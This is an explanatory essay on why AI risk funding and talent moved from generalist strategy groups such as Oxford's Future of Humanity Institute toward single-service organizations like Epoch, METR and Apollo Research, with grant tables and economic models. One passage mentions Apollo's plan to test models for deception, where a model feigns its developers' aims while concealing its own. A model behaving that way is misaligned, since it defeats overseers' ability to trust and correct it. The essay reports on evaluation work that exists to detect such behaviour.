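# Why single-service organizations displaced generalist AI strategy research groups

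## What generalist strategy groups and single-service organizations did

Research on the catastrophic risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) developed in a handful of small research groups during the 2000s and 2010s. One of the best known was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005. FHI was a generalist strategy group, one that asks what people should do overall about advanced AI and picks its questions across disciplines. In 2022 and 2023, much of the new effort on AI risk policy went into single-service organizations, which each supply one kind of output, such as tests of AI models, data on AI trends or public opinion polls, and leave overall strategy to others. FHI shrank during those two years and closed in April 2024.

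Generalist strategy groups and single-service organizations answer different questions. Suppose a government official is deciding whether to require AI developers to apply for a licence. A single-service organization can tell the official how a model scored on a test, or what share of voters like the idea. A generalist strategy group tries to work out whether licensing would make a good outcome more likely. The official's decision depends on an answer to that question, even if the answer is only assumed.

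### How FHI worked

FHI's members tried to find important topics that almost nobody was studying, show that research on them could make progress, and pass each topic to others once it had matured, according to the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg was a long-serving researcher there and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

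Human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or other technology to improve human abilities, went through most of this cycle. It was the subject of FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, and the resulting books became standard references. By about 2010 the institute judged that the field would matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and the academic debate had settled into a few fixed positions, so most members moved on. A later project began when the reinsurance company Amlin asked whether insurers endangered their whole industry by relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophes. FHI and Amlin developed a way to score that risk by 2015. Another Oxford institute then took over the research because it had never fit naturally with FHI's other work.

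AI became a main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote side papers, and the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

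Much of the daily work at FHI was conversation. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff, and people stood at research meetings because there weren't enough chairs. Sandberg often failed to reach the office in the morning because colleagues started a research conversation on the way. FHI produced papers, books, policy reports, briefings for parliamentarians and, above all, concepts.

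Many of the concepts belonged to macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Bostrom pioneered the field, according to the *Macrostrategy* entry on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Macrostrategists at FHI looked for "crucial considerations", points that radically change the value of a course of action once noticed. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down.

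A paper that Bostrom wrote in 2003, before FHI existed, shows the pattern. He argued that if what matters is the total amount of good in the universe, caution is more important than speed. The available resources are so vast that every year of delay in reaching them wastes an enormous amount of potential value, which seems to favour the fastest possible progress. But a delay forfeits only a tiny fraction of that value, while extinction would forfeit all of it.

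Another of FHI's concepts, the "unilateralist's curse", bears more directly on policy. It applies to actions that affect everyone even if only one party takes them, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each of ten well-meaning laboratories has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each additional laboratory raises that chance, even if it is careful, unless the laboratories coordinate. This is a real result about strategy, but an outsider might struggle to say which discipline it belongs to or how much a funder should pay for it.

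By 2017 FHI's members had concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since developers and governments would still have to put it into practice. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined that year to set up the Governance of AI Program. Its researchers worked on a wide range of subjects. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities, others proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI across humanity, and Dafoe co-wrote a study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. FHI researchers also surveyed AI experts on when they expected human-level AI, the kind of product a single-service organization might sell. The program became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

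### Disentanglement research

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) coined the term "disentanglement research" for the hardest part of this work, which is clarifying ideas and questions in a field that does not yet have agreed concepts, questions or methods. Carrick Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. Flynn compared disentanglement to quantitative research or conceptual analysis, as a way of working that could apply to any field but that AI strategy needed a great deal of.

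Flynn thought that people should hold off on most concrete AI policy proposals. Nobody knew whether looser intellectual property law for machine learning would help or harm, or whether a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents was a good idea. Laws are difficult to reverse once they pass, and arms races are easier to start than to stop. Flynn could name only three or four proposals that were already safe to make, including funding safety research and avoiding an arms race. Disentanglement had to come first, to turn the confusion into questions that ordinary specialists could study. Their answers would lead to recommendations, which a much larger number of people could then carry out.

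It was hard to find anyone to do the first step, disentanglement. Flynn, who admitted trying it and failing, thought good disentanglement was easy to recognize afterwards, but that it was nearly impossible to predict who could do it unless they had done it before.

Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, supplied an example for the post, the question of how AI development could plausibly unfold and how the policy implications of each possibility differ. The question is entangled because the people with the strongest views on it could not make one another understand them. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated it at length, using terms such as "recursive self-improvement" that had no settled meaning.

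A researcher might start breaking down the question by describing the two extremes. In one, AI improves steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution. In the other, it jumps from roughly present-day systems to systems that outdo people at nearly everything. The next step is to define the vague terms, so that people can tell whether they disagree. The researcher can then divide the possibilities into a complete set of scenarios that do not overlap. Jade Leung, another colleague, suggested this as one form a useful result might take.

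It makes sense to compare policies only at that point. For example, a rule that obliges developers to report accidents is more likely to help if progress is steady, because regulators learn from small accidents as they accumulate. If progress jumps suddenly, the first serious accident could come too late for anyone to learn much. The next question is therefore which scenario is more likely. Some of the evidence is measurable, such as how fast developers have been increasing the computing power they put into their models.

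The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence of how a well-placed insider saw the field in 2017, not of Flynn's present view. Even then, some reviewers of the draft questioned how central this kind of research was and asked whether the field already had enough concrete questions to work on. The EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* entry still defines the term in Flynn's words.

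Readers objected in the comments. One argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that complex organizations may be easier to understand from the bottom up than by theorizing. The commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, said that if ten clever outsiders were asked for a neat set of hypotheses about it, they would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. The commenter thought would-be strategists should spend their time working inside institutions, or at least dealing with them, even if the issues they handle there are less important.

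This objection seems right about some questions but weaker on others. A former official knows, as a philosopher does not, whether a ministry would enforce a reporting rule. But nobody has years of experience with a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so there is no insider to ask about one. Flynn had also partly allowed for the objection by listing experience in government, diplomacy and defence among the skills the field lacked.

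Another commenter criticized the advice to wait, arguing that governments were going to make AI policy anyway and that less careful people would shape it if the strategists held back. A third had searched FHI's website for the term "disentanglement research" and found nothing, so they asked for three good examples with a sentence or so on each. Flynn had only just invented the term, so the empty search proves little, but someone who wanted to join the field still could not tell what its most important kind of research looked like.

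### The three services

It is much easier for an outsider to see what a single-service organization produces. Some run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Typically the tester writes a task, gives the model the tools for it, lets it work and scores the result. ARC Evals, which began as a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) and is now METR, has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. Apollo Research (2023), in London, set out to test for deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while concealing that it does not. It planned to break deception into component concepts and capabilities and design experiments for each, which is a small-scale form of disentanglement.

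Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* introduced an organization that gathers data on trends in AI development and uses them to forecast when and how AI might transform society. Its founders had already published figures on the training compute of more than 100 models. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch planned to use the data to set the parameters of its forecasting models, and to use those models to identify which trends most deserved study.

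Polling gives legislators figures on public opinion that they can use immediately. Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute to advocate oversight of AI, and it opened with a survey of 1,001 American voters that YouGov ran from 18 to 21 July 2023. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The Benton Institute's summary under the same title (2023) reports that 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

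"Single-service" is a rough label. Apollo Research also planned to study the inner workings of models and advise lawmakers. Epoch kept open the option of working on AI governance questions as they arose. METR helped develop the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies of that kind. This is a strategic proposal, although it centres on evaluations.

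In 2017, Flynn quoted Dafoe's comparison of AI strategy to building a new city. Somebody has to study the materials, such as the price and strength of steel, while others study what developers, residents and businesses want, draw up masterplans, or write the rules. In this analogy, none of the four single-service organizations was set up to draw up the masterplan. Epoch studies the steel, the AI Policy Institute asks the residents what they want, and the two evaluation organizations could be said to load-test the beams.

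### The sequence of events

Sandberg supplies most of the dates for FHI. The dates for the newer organizations come from their own announcements, including Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* and METR's dated list of posts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | FHI launches the Governance of AI Program. Flynn's post appears on 27 September. |
| 2018 | Dafoe publishes the program's research agenda. |
| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising. |
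| 2021 | The Governance of AI Program leaves Oxford and becomes GovAI. |
| April 2022 | Epoch starts work. |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX goes bankrupt, and the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of grants for work on AI risk, collapses with it. OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November. |
| 29 May 2023 | Apollo Research announces its launch. |
| August 2023 | The AI Policy Institute launches with its first poll. |
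| 19 September 2023 | ARC Evals announces that it will leave ARC. |
| 4 December 2023 | ARC Evals becomes METR. |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes. |

METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation, which puts its start in 2022. ChatGPT's release can help explain the founding of Apollo Research and the AI Policy Institute, but not that of Epoch, which was already operating months earlier.

### Five explanations

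One explanation is that funders preferred work whose results they could measure. Another is that abstract strategy research was yielding less than it once had, so talented people looked for more productive work. Policymakers may also have created demand, because they wanted numbers and test results once ChatGPT had caught their attention. Narrow organizations may have appealed to people because a group that only runs tests or tracks computing power can look neutral to those who disagree on other questions. Finally, the generalist groups may have shrunk for unrelated reasons, such as FHI's troubles with its university, and would have done so even if nobody had founded Epoch or METR.

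It is disputed whether single-service organizations "displaced" the generalists, in the sense of taking money, people or influence the generalists would otherwise have had. FHI's hiring freeze began two years before Epoch existed, and Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy for the decline. FHI had also always meant to hand topics on, and Flynn had hoped in 2017 that strategy research would create work for dozens or hundreds of specialists. On that reading, the single-service organizations are the generalists' successors. But Flynn expected the specialists to arrive after the strategic questions had become clear, and it is doubtful that those questions were clear by then.

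## The case that funders preferred measurable work

Grantmakers who fund AI strategy research may have no way to tell which of it is good. Suppose one group applies to develop a new theory of international competition over AI, and another applies to record the training compute of 500 models. A grantmaker can check the compute records by looking up a few entries. An error in the theory might go unnoticed for ten years, and any experts the grantmaker consults will probably disagree about the theory. Even grantmakers who think the theory matters more might fund the compute records, because they can be confident of getting something for the money. People who want to start organizations notice which applications succeed and plan accordingly.

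One funder's preferences could have had a large effect. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more to work on catastrophic AI risk in this period than anyone else. It also advised other philanthropists, but wrote in an open call for AI governance proposals that each of them gave far less to the issue than it did. If Open Philanthropy's staff could not evaluate a strategy group, that group had few other places to apply.

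### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, which covers the laws, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good projects in the field to give money away as quickly as it wanted. He attributed this to three bottlenecks.

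One problem was a shortage of suitable people. Muehlhauser wanted longtermists, people who put great moral weight on the long-term future. He guessed that there were a few thousand, and few of those had the skills or experience for AI governance. Most of the grants had therefore gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and might never have heard of the idea.

Paying outsiders works well if the funder knows what to ask for, but Muehlhauser did not. He lacked what he called strategic clarity, meaning he could not tell which intermediate goals, such as passing a licensing law, would make a good final outcome more likely. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. The veterans did not even agree on whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more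 or less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more veterans.

Research might have settled which goals to pursue, but such research is hard to define and scope, especially for people who do not share the longtermist perspective, because the outcomes people have in mind affect how they approach a question. Muehlhauser therefore could not give outsiders useful instructions until the goals were clear, and only a handful of insiders could do the research that might clarify them.

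An earlier post, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), calls part of the problem "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad for society. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. In an invented example, a law has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units, a fifth of its value to a funder who was sure it would help. Many goals that look attractive at first fall below the funder's standard once the calculation includes this uncertainty.

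Muehlhauser warned readers against rushing into strategy research. Several people, including him, had tried it, and he was not sure they had produced much clarity. He thought it very hard to make such work "likely correct, convincing to others, and thorough enough to be action-guiding". He said people who wanted to try should usually first study many subjects, talk to veterans and work in government or a leading AI company. Or they could answer narrow questions that a better-placed person had picked out, even without knowing why the answers mattered, which is close to what a single-service organization does.

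In a note, Muehlhauser listed the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative, most of which was quantitative or empirical. The list included OpenAI's measurements of how training compute had grown and how models improve with scale, and a series on the semiconductor supply chain from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also included Open Philanthropy's own reports on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The exception was *The Age of Em*, in which Robin Hanson speculates in detail about a society of emulated human minds.

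FHI published nothing on that list, although Sandberg mentions that Hanson was one of its research associates. The list also starts too late to include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Several of the quantitative items addressed generalist questions, such as whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Muehlhauser seems to have wanted answers he could check to big questions, rather than narrower questions.

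Muehlhauser took a long time to judge even checkable work. Saif Khan wrote many of the semiconductor papers, and after reading five of them Muehlhauser still could not tell whether Khan was making real strategic progress. He was convinced at around the eighth paper, about two years after Khan began. Few grantmakers can wait that long before deciding whether to renew a grant, and a theory of international competition would presumably take longer to judge.

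### The multitask model

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of how a preference for measurable work can change what people produce. In their model, an employer (the "principal") pays a worker (the "agent") who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

In a simple version, the agent puts effort *e*₁ into collecting data and *e*₂ into strategy. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the data work, *x* = *e*₁ + noise, and pays a wage *w* = *a* + *bx*, where *a* is a fixed salary and *b* is a bonus rate. The burden on the agent depends only on total effort, *e*₁ + *e*₂, so moving an hour from strategy to data adds no burden and raises expected pay by *b*. If *b* is even slightly above zero, an agent who cares only about pay and effort does no strategy at all. If *b* is zero, an agent who is willing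 to do some work for a salary has no financial reason to neglect strategy. When the principal needs both tasks done, the best bonus for data can therefore be zero, even though data work is easy to measure.

Suppose a research group has ten staff, each of whom can produce either one dataset or one strategy paper a year. Datasets and strategy papers are useful only in combination, so the value of a year's work is the number of datasets multiplied by the number of papers. Five of each gives 25, while ten datasets and no papers give 0. A funder who cannot judge strategy papers pays $150,000 per dataset. The group earns $750,000 if it splits its staff evenly and $1.5 million if everyone collects data, so it has a strong reason to give up strategy, even though its work would then have no value. If the funder instead paid a fixed $1.5 million, the group would lose no money by keeping five people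 on strategy.

Holmström and Milgrom also argued that it can make sense to give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with a strong bonus, and the others to an agent on a fixed salary. In the example, the funder could pay a data organization with five staff $150,000 per dataset and give five strategists a fixed $750,000. The value is 25 again, and the cost is still $1.5 million. On this view, single-service organizations are fine as long as somebody also supports strategists without demanding countable results.

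Applying the model to AI risk grants is an inference. Holmström and Milgrom were thinking of employees and contractors, and these organizations received lump-sum grants, not payments per dataset. Any pressure toward measurable work would have had to come from renewals, or from founders' guesses about which projects a funder would like.

FHI faced this kind of pressure in its early years. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and according to Sandberg they felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic work. They sometimes studied less relevant topics to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg quotes an online commenter who attributed the lack of focus to a shortage of unrestricted money and feared that private donors would take the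 less relevant papers as a reason not to give. The pressure at that time came from academic funders, and the countable output was journal articles. Open Philanthropy's money later relieved this pressure.

### Where Open Philanthropy's money went

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and agreed to give up to £13.3 million more in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg calls the funding "generous and unrestricted", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy would pay only for work it could measure.

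Open Philanthropy's 2018 funding for FHI was not entirely unrestricted. It covered AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy over three years, but the largest parts were for a training programme and for hiring and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) mentions £6 million up front, with further money for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy was therefore fairly specific about whom FHI should hire, but not about what they should produce. The arrangement was close to the fixed salary in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

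Open Philanthropy's funding of FHI's Research Scholars Programme is especially hard to explain if funders preferred measurable work, because the programme trained generalists. FHI started it because job applicants were too focused on narrow topics and showed too little interest in connecting their research with other people's. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn to work more broadly.

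FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 money because its faculty limited and then froze hiring, so lack of money from Open Philanthropy cannot be why it shrank. Open Philanthropy kept supporting FHI after the freeze began, granting $400,000 for administration in November 2021 through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* records a $2.5 million grant to GovAI, newly independent of Oxford, to do research and train newcomers. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, works in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

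Single-service organizations got money quickly too. Epoch's first large grant came two months after it started work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Epoch later asked donors for $6.07 million over two years. Its appeal quoted the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who praised it for analysing trends "rather than speculating". Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million, more than Epoch had publicly asked for. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates that grant to April 2023. Apollo Research received startup money within about a month of its launch, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, and a larger grant in 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support*.

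The table lists the main grants to both kinds of organization from 2021 to 2024. It includes the AI governance work of Rethink Priorities, a research organization that also studies animal welfare and runs surveys.

| Kind of group | Recipient and purpose | Award date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | FHI, early-career researchers | 2021 | $3,121,861 | Open Philanthropy |
| Generalist | Rethink Priorities, AI governance contract | July 2021 | $612,185 | Open Philanthropy |
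| Generalist | FHI, administration | November 2021 | $400,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Generalist | GovAI, research and training | December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Good Ventures |
| Generalist | Rethink Priorities, AI governance research | March 2022 | $2,728,319 | Open Philanthropy |
| Single-service | Epoch, general support | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Single-service | Epoch, general support | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | Open Philanthropy |
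| Generalist | GovAI, general support | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | Good Ventures |
| Single-service | Apollo Research, startup costs | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Open Philanthropy |
| Single-service | Apollo Research, general support | May 2024 | $2,178,700 | Good Ventures |
| Generalist | GovAI, general support | October 2024 | $2,500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Generalist | GovAI, general support (two grants) | November 2024 | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |

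In 2021 and 2022 the generalist groups received $9.4 million and the single-service organizations $2.0 million. In 2023 and 2024 the generalists received $6.5 million and the single-service organizations $10.6 million. The generalists still received more over the four years, about $15.9 million against $12.6 million. The shift fits the idea of a funder turning toward measurable work, but a single grant to Epoch makes up almost two-thirds of the later single-service total, and without it the generalists would have stayed ahead in 2023 and 2024. FHI could also take on little more money after 2020, whatever the funder preferred.

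The totals depend on which grants one counts. The table leaves out two 2022 grants, together worth $1.5 million, to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, which covers the larger one, describes the center as an organization that researches how to align AI with human interests and does not mention evaluations. The table also leaves out some much bigger grants. Open Philanthropy gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $13.3 million in March 2022 for research on AI trends and impacts. Sometime after December 2022, it recommended $10.1 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts. Counting those two would put measurable work well ahead. On the other side, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $4.8 million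 for AI governance in July 2022.

Open Philanthropy was still funding both kinds of work in early 2025. It lists $4.1 million for Epoch and $3.6 million for further trends research at MIT, but also $3.0 million in general support for GovAI and $5.4 million for a new AI governance initiative at Oxford.

### Strategy research inside the funder

Open Philanthropy also did generalist research itself, in long reports it called "worldview investigations". In each, it tried to give a tentative, quantitative answer to a fundamental question, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align. The reports on timelines that Muehlhauser found informative were part of this work and total about 355,000 words.

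Open Philanthropy also paid others to do generalist research. It gave Epoch, a specialist in data, $188,558 for worldview investigations. In August 2023 it awarded $225,000 in prizes for arguments about the big picture, according to its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*. Similarly, it hoped the research under its 2021 contract with Rethink Priorities, for which Muehlhauser was the investigator, would inform its own strategy for AI policy grants.

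A funder may also buy narrow products because it does its own strategic thinking and mainly needs outsiders to supply inputs, such as compute data or test results. Its staff might be able to judge a strategy paper and still prefer to write their own. An independent strategy group would then struggle to win grants because it was competing with the funder's own researchers, rather than because its work was hard to judge.

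In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (April 2023), Muehlhauser recalled his earlier uncertainty, wrote that much had changed, and listed 12 intermediate goals that he thought would probably help. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, safety tests with some evaluation by independent auditors, and tracking of the most powerful chips. Goals like these create work for specialists, such as designing the tests or measuring training compute to see whether a rule applies. If Muehlhauser's thinking guided the grants, Open Philanthropy may have funded measurement because it now had a use for the results.

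But he was far from certain. He was giving his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's, about other people's ideas. None had received enough scrutiny, and he warned that there were many ways they could do more harm than good. In a footnote he admitted that within a year he had gone from weakly favouring American subsidies for chipmaking and AI research to weakly opposing them. He was still unsure whether some policies would do more good than harm, though less unsure than before. The list also can't explain Epoch's first grant, which came ten months earlier.

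### The loss of FTX money

Muehlhauser complained in 2021 that he had more money than good projects. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy had the reverse problem. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but warned that it expected to set a higher standard. The fall in the share price of Meta, the source of much of its money, worsened the shortage.

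In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how the staff had set that standard. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking, for any two, which they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged the rankings, and the staff divided the merged list into tiers. In future they would fund all grants at least as good as those in tier 4, and tier 5 grants only under certain conditions. About 40% of the longtermist money from those 18 months had gone to grants in the top four tiers, and about 70% to grants in the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money had gone to grants that would have met the new standard.

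One condition for tier 5 was that a grant should not take too long to investigate, which may have hurt strategy research. A grantmaker might need weeks to work out whether a new theory makes sense, while a proposal to collect data is quicker to check. If both are borderline, the data proposal has the advantage. This effect on strategy research is an inference, since Karnofsky did not break the figures down by type of research.

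In the rest of the procedure, the staff combined rough estimates of impact with their own intuitions, which suggests that they did not trust only numbers. Karnofsky had seen several attempts to calculate the value of grants per dollar, but none had persuaded him to depart from his informal judgement. The funding shortage affected measurable work too. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, had recommended $200,000 for the prediction market company Manifold. In a June 2023 update included in the fund's *April 2023* (2023), the grantmaker called that sum "arguably much more costly now than a year ago".

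FTX's collapse removed another large funder, so applicants had even fewer alternatives if Open Philanthropy's staff failed to see the point of a project. The collapse came too late to start the change, because Epoch had already been operating for seven months. It also did not lead to a general retreat by Open Philanthropy, since Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay level or rise.

### Complaints about illegible research

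Applicants could find Open Philanthropy's decisions hard to understand. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, who worked with people starting charities, asked for the full ranking of grants. The commenter could not tell how much the funder relied on trust in the people running a project and how much on expected results. This made the commenter's team more hesitant to start organizations that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants.

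A more recent complaint is that large funders overlook "illegible" research, which outsiders cannot easily judge. In an online discussion about giving, one participant advised small donors with specialist knowledge to look for projects that general grantmakers could not evaluate. Examples included conceptual research that requires a lot of background, excellent researchers without credentials, and plans that depend on a long chain of reasoning. Much of FHI's work would have fitted that description. Private donors have supported at least one newer strategy group, Forethought. But the participant did not name any strategy project that a large funder had turned down, so the complaint is a reasonable suspicion with little evidence.

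Others have complained that funders pay for too much abstract work. A series of forum posts in 2025 argued that most AI governance research was too academic to influence anyone, and that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate. The writer wanted to move money and jobs from research into advocacy, but did not expect many funders to agree.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen explained the organization's choices without directly answering the complaint about illegible research. They wrote that in the early years they had given grantees a lot of freedom and had supported many who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies, which they regarded as a strength. Their current approach puts more weight on "visibility", which means finding out what AI systems can do, and their main example is evaluations. They also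 value strategic analysis of catastrophic risks, which they list after evaluations, next to forecasting and journalism.

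## The case that abstract strategy research was yielding less

Funders and researchers may have turned away from strategy research because it no longer produced much. The most important ideas about AI and the long-term future came early. By 2014, Bostrom and others had argued that preventing extinction matters more than speeding up progress, that human technology is more likely than nature to cause extinction, and that advanced AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. These ideas changed what their readers thought was worth working on. Later researchers mostly refined them, and in 2021 Muehlhauser found that veterans of the field still couldn't agree on which policies would do more good than harm. Someone choosing a career then might reasonably have concluded that a year of testing models would achieve more than another year of theorizing.

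People who say that abstract strategy research was yielding less could mean that the big ideas had run out, that they had become harder to find, or that the research had succeeded and specialists were now carrying it forward. If the ideas had run out, little was lost when the generalist groups shrank. If they were only harder to find, the groups could still have been worth their cost, since one new idea can change how everyone else spends their money. If the research had succeeded, the specialist organizations are its result.

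New ideas can become harder to find well before a field runs out of them. Suppose a field has 20 big ideas to discover, all equally difficult, and a team has a 10% chance of finding each one in a given year. The team expects to find two in its first year. Once ten of the ideas are known, it expects to find only one a year, even though half of them remain undiscovered. In practice the decline would probably be steeper, because people tend to find the easiest ideas first.

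### The 2020 discussion of new insights

In 2020 the researcher Max Daniel asked other longtermists what major new insights their field had produced since 2015. He counted only original discoveries, not the spread of older ideas. His examples from before 2015 were longtermism itself, the claim that human activity threatens extinction more than natural events do, and the claim that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and not necessarily for the better. He considered the unilateralist's curse a borderline case. This standard is so high that many healthy academic fields would go years without meeting it.

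Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering in the long-term future, answered that there had been no new insights that major. He still thought macrostrategy was valuable and had made significant progress, mostly through smaller insights and by refining and spreading ideas that were not strictly new. People were taking more causes seriously than in 2015, such as the danger from malevolent leaders, and their views on AI had become more varied. In 2015 most discussion followed Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture, but by 2020 people disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, whether it would act as a single agent, and whether it might be safe by default. Baumann thought this change counted as major, although it was hardly a single insight and critics had made many of the points before 2015.

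Another of his examples was "patient" longtermism, the view that donors should often invest their money and give it away later. The economist Philip Trammell had recently developed the argument. Interest rates partly reward people for waiting, and a donor who cares equally about people at all times doesn't need that reward. Suppose savings earn 5% a year, of which 3% makes up for money doing less good as people get richer and 2% rewards savers for waiting. A patient donor then does about 2% more good for each year of waiting. After 50 years the donation does 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times as much good, provided nobody has stolen or misused the money.

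It was hard to establish whether this argument was new. Baumann noted that Robin Hanson had written about patient giving in 2011 and that Benjamin Franklin had arguably practised it in 1790. Others remembered the AI researcher Paul Christiano making the point about impatience at a weekend gathering around 2014, or recalled private conversations between 2008 and 2012. Hardly any of this was in print. One participant asked the veterans to publish whatever else they had worked out privately, so that newcomers wouldn't have to rediscover it. A field that keeps its ideas in conversations, as FHI often did, can look less productive than it is, and it wastes effort rediscovering them.

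Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, objected to the question's use of "major insights", which she found somewhat loaded because it seemed to count only highly conceptual points that overturn accepted views. A few early arguments had greatly changed what people prioritized, but she attributed that to the topic being new. Since 2015 she had seen good work on when transformative AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, dangers that *Superintelligence* had not covered, and futures in which many AI systems compete. None of it was definitive, but she found it useful for deciding where Open Philanthropy's money should go.

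Cotra's answer is evidence that later strategy research guided some action, since it was guiding the field's largest funder. She was not a neutral judge, because she did this kind of research herself, and Muehlhauser, who worked at the same organization, was more pessimistic about it a year later. Cotra wanted the world to invest much more in the work, and thought the main obstacle was that it was hard to break into well-defined problems that many people could start on quickly.

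### The argument for specialization

One contributor to the discussion argued that longtermist research should divide up its tasks and train specialists. Few people in the field could even answer a question about ordinary applied statistics. In the field's early years, a single person could have an insight and act on it, such as realizing that the best charities do far more good than typical ones, but most of the easy insights of that kind were gone. In mature sciences, the answer to a complex question emerges from many people's work, and nobody holds all of it in their head. Similarly, courts settle disputes fairly without relying on exceptionally wise judges, because judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers have separate roles.

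The contributor would rather have ten thorough studies of narrow questions than ten shallow attempts at a big one, even if eight of the thorough studies were useless. Other researchers could build on the remaining two, which they could rarely do with a shallow study. For example, people use economic historians' estimates of past growth in arguments about AI, which the historians probably never expected. The contributor also admired a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on economic growth and existential risk. It had not changed their mind about whether faster growth is good, but they expected to be in a great position to judge after 10 to 100 papers like it.

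This is close to an argument for an organization like Epoch, two years before Epoch existed. Later researchers could use figures on training compute just as they could use figures on past growth. But the contributor also wanted each narrow question to connect plausibly to the big one. Somebody has to choose the ten questions and combine the answers, and a field of only data collectors and model testers would have nobody to do that.

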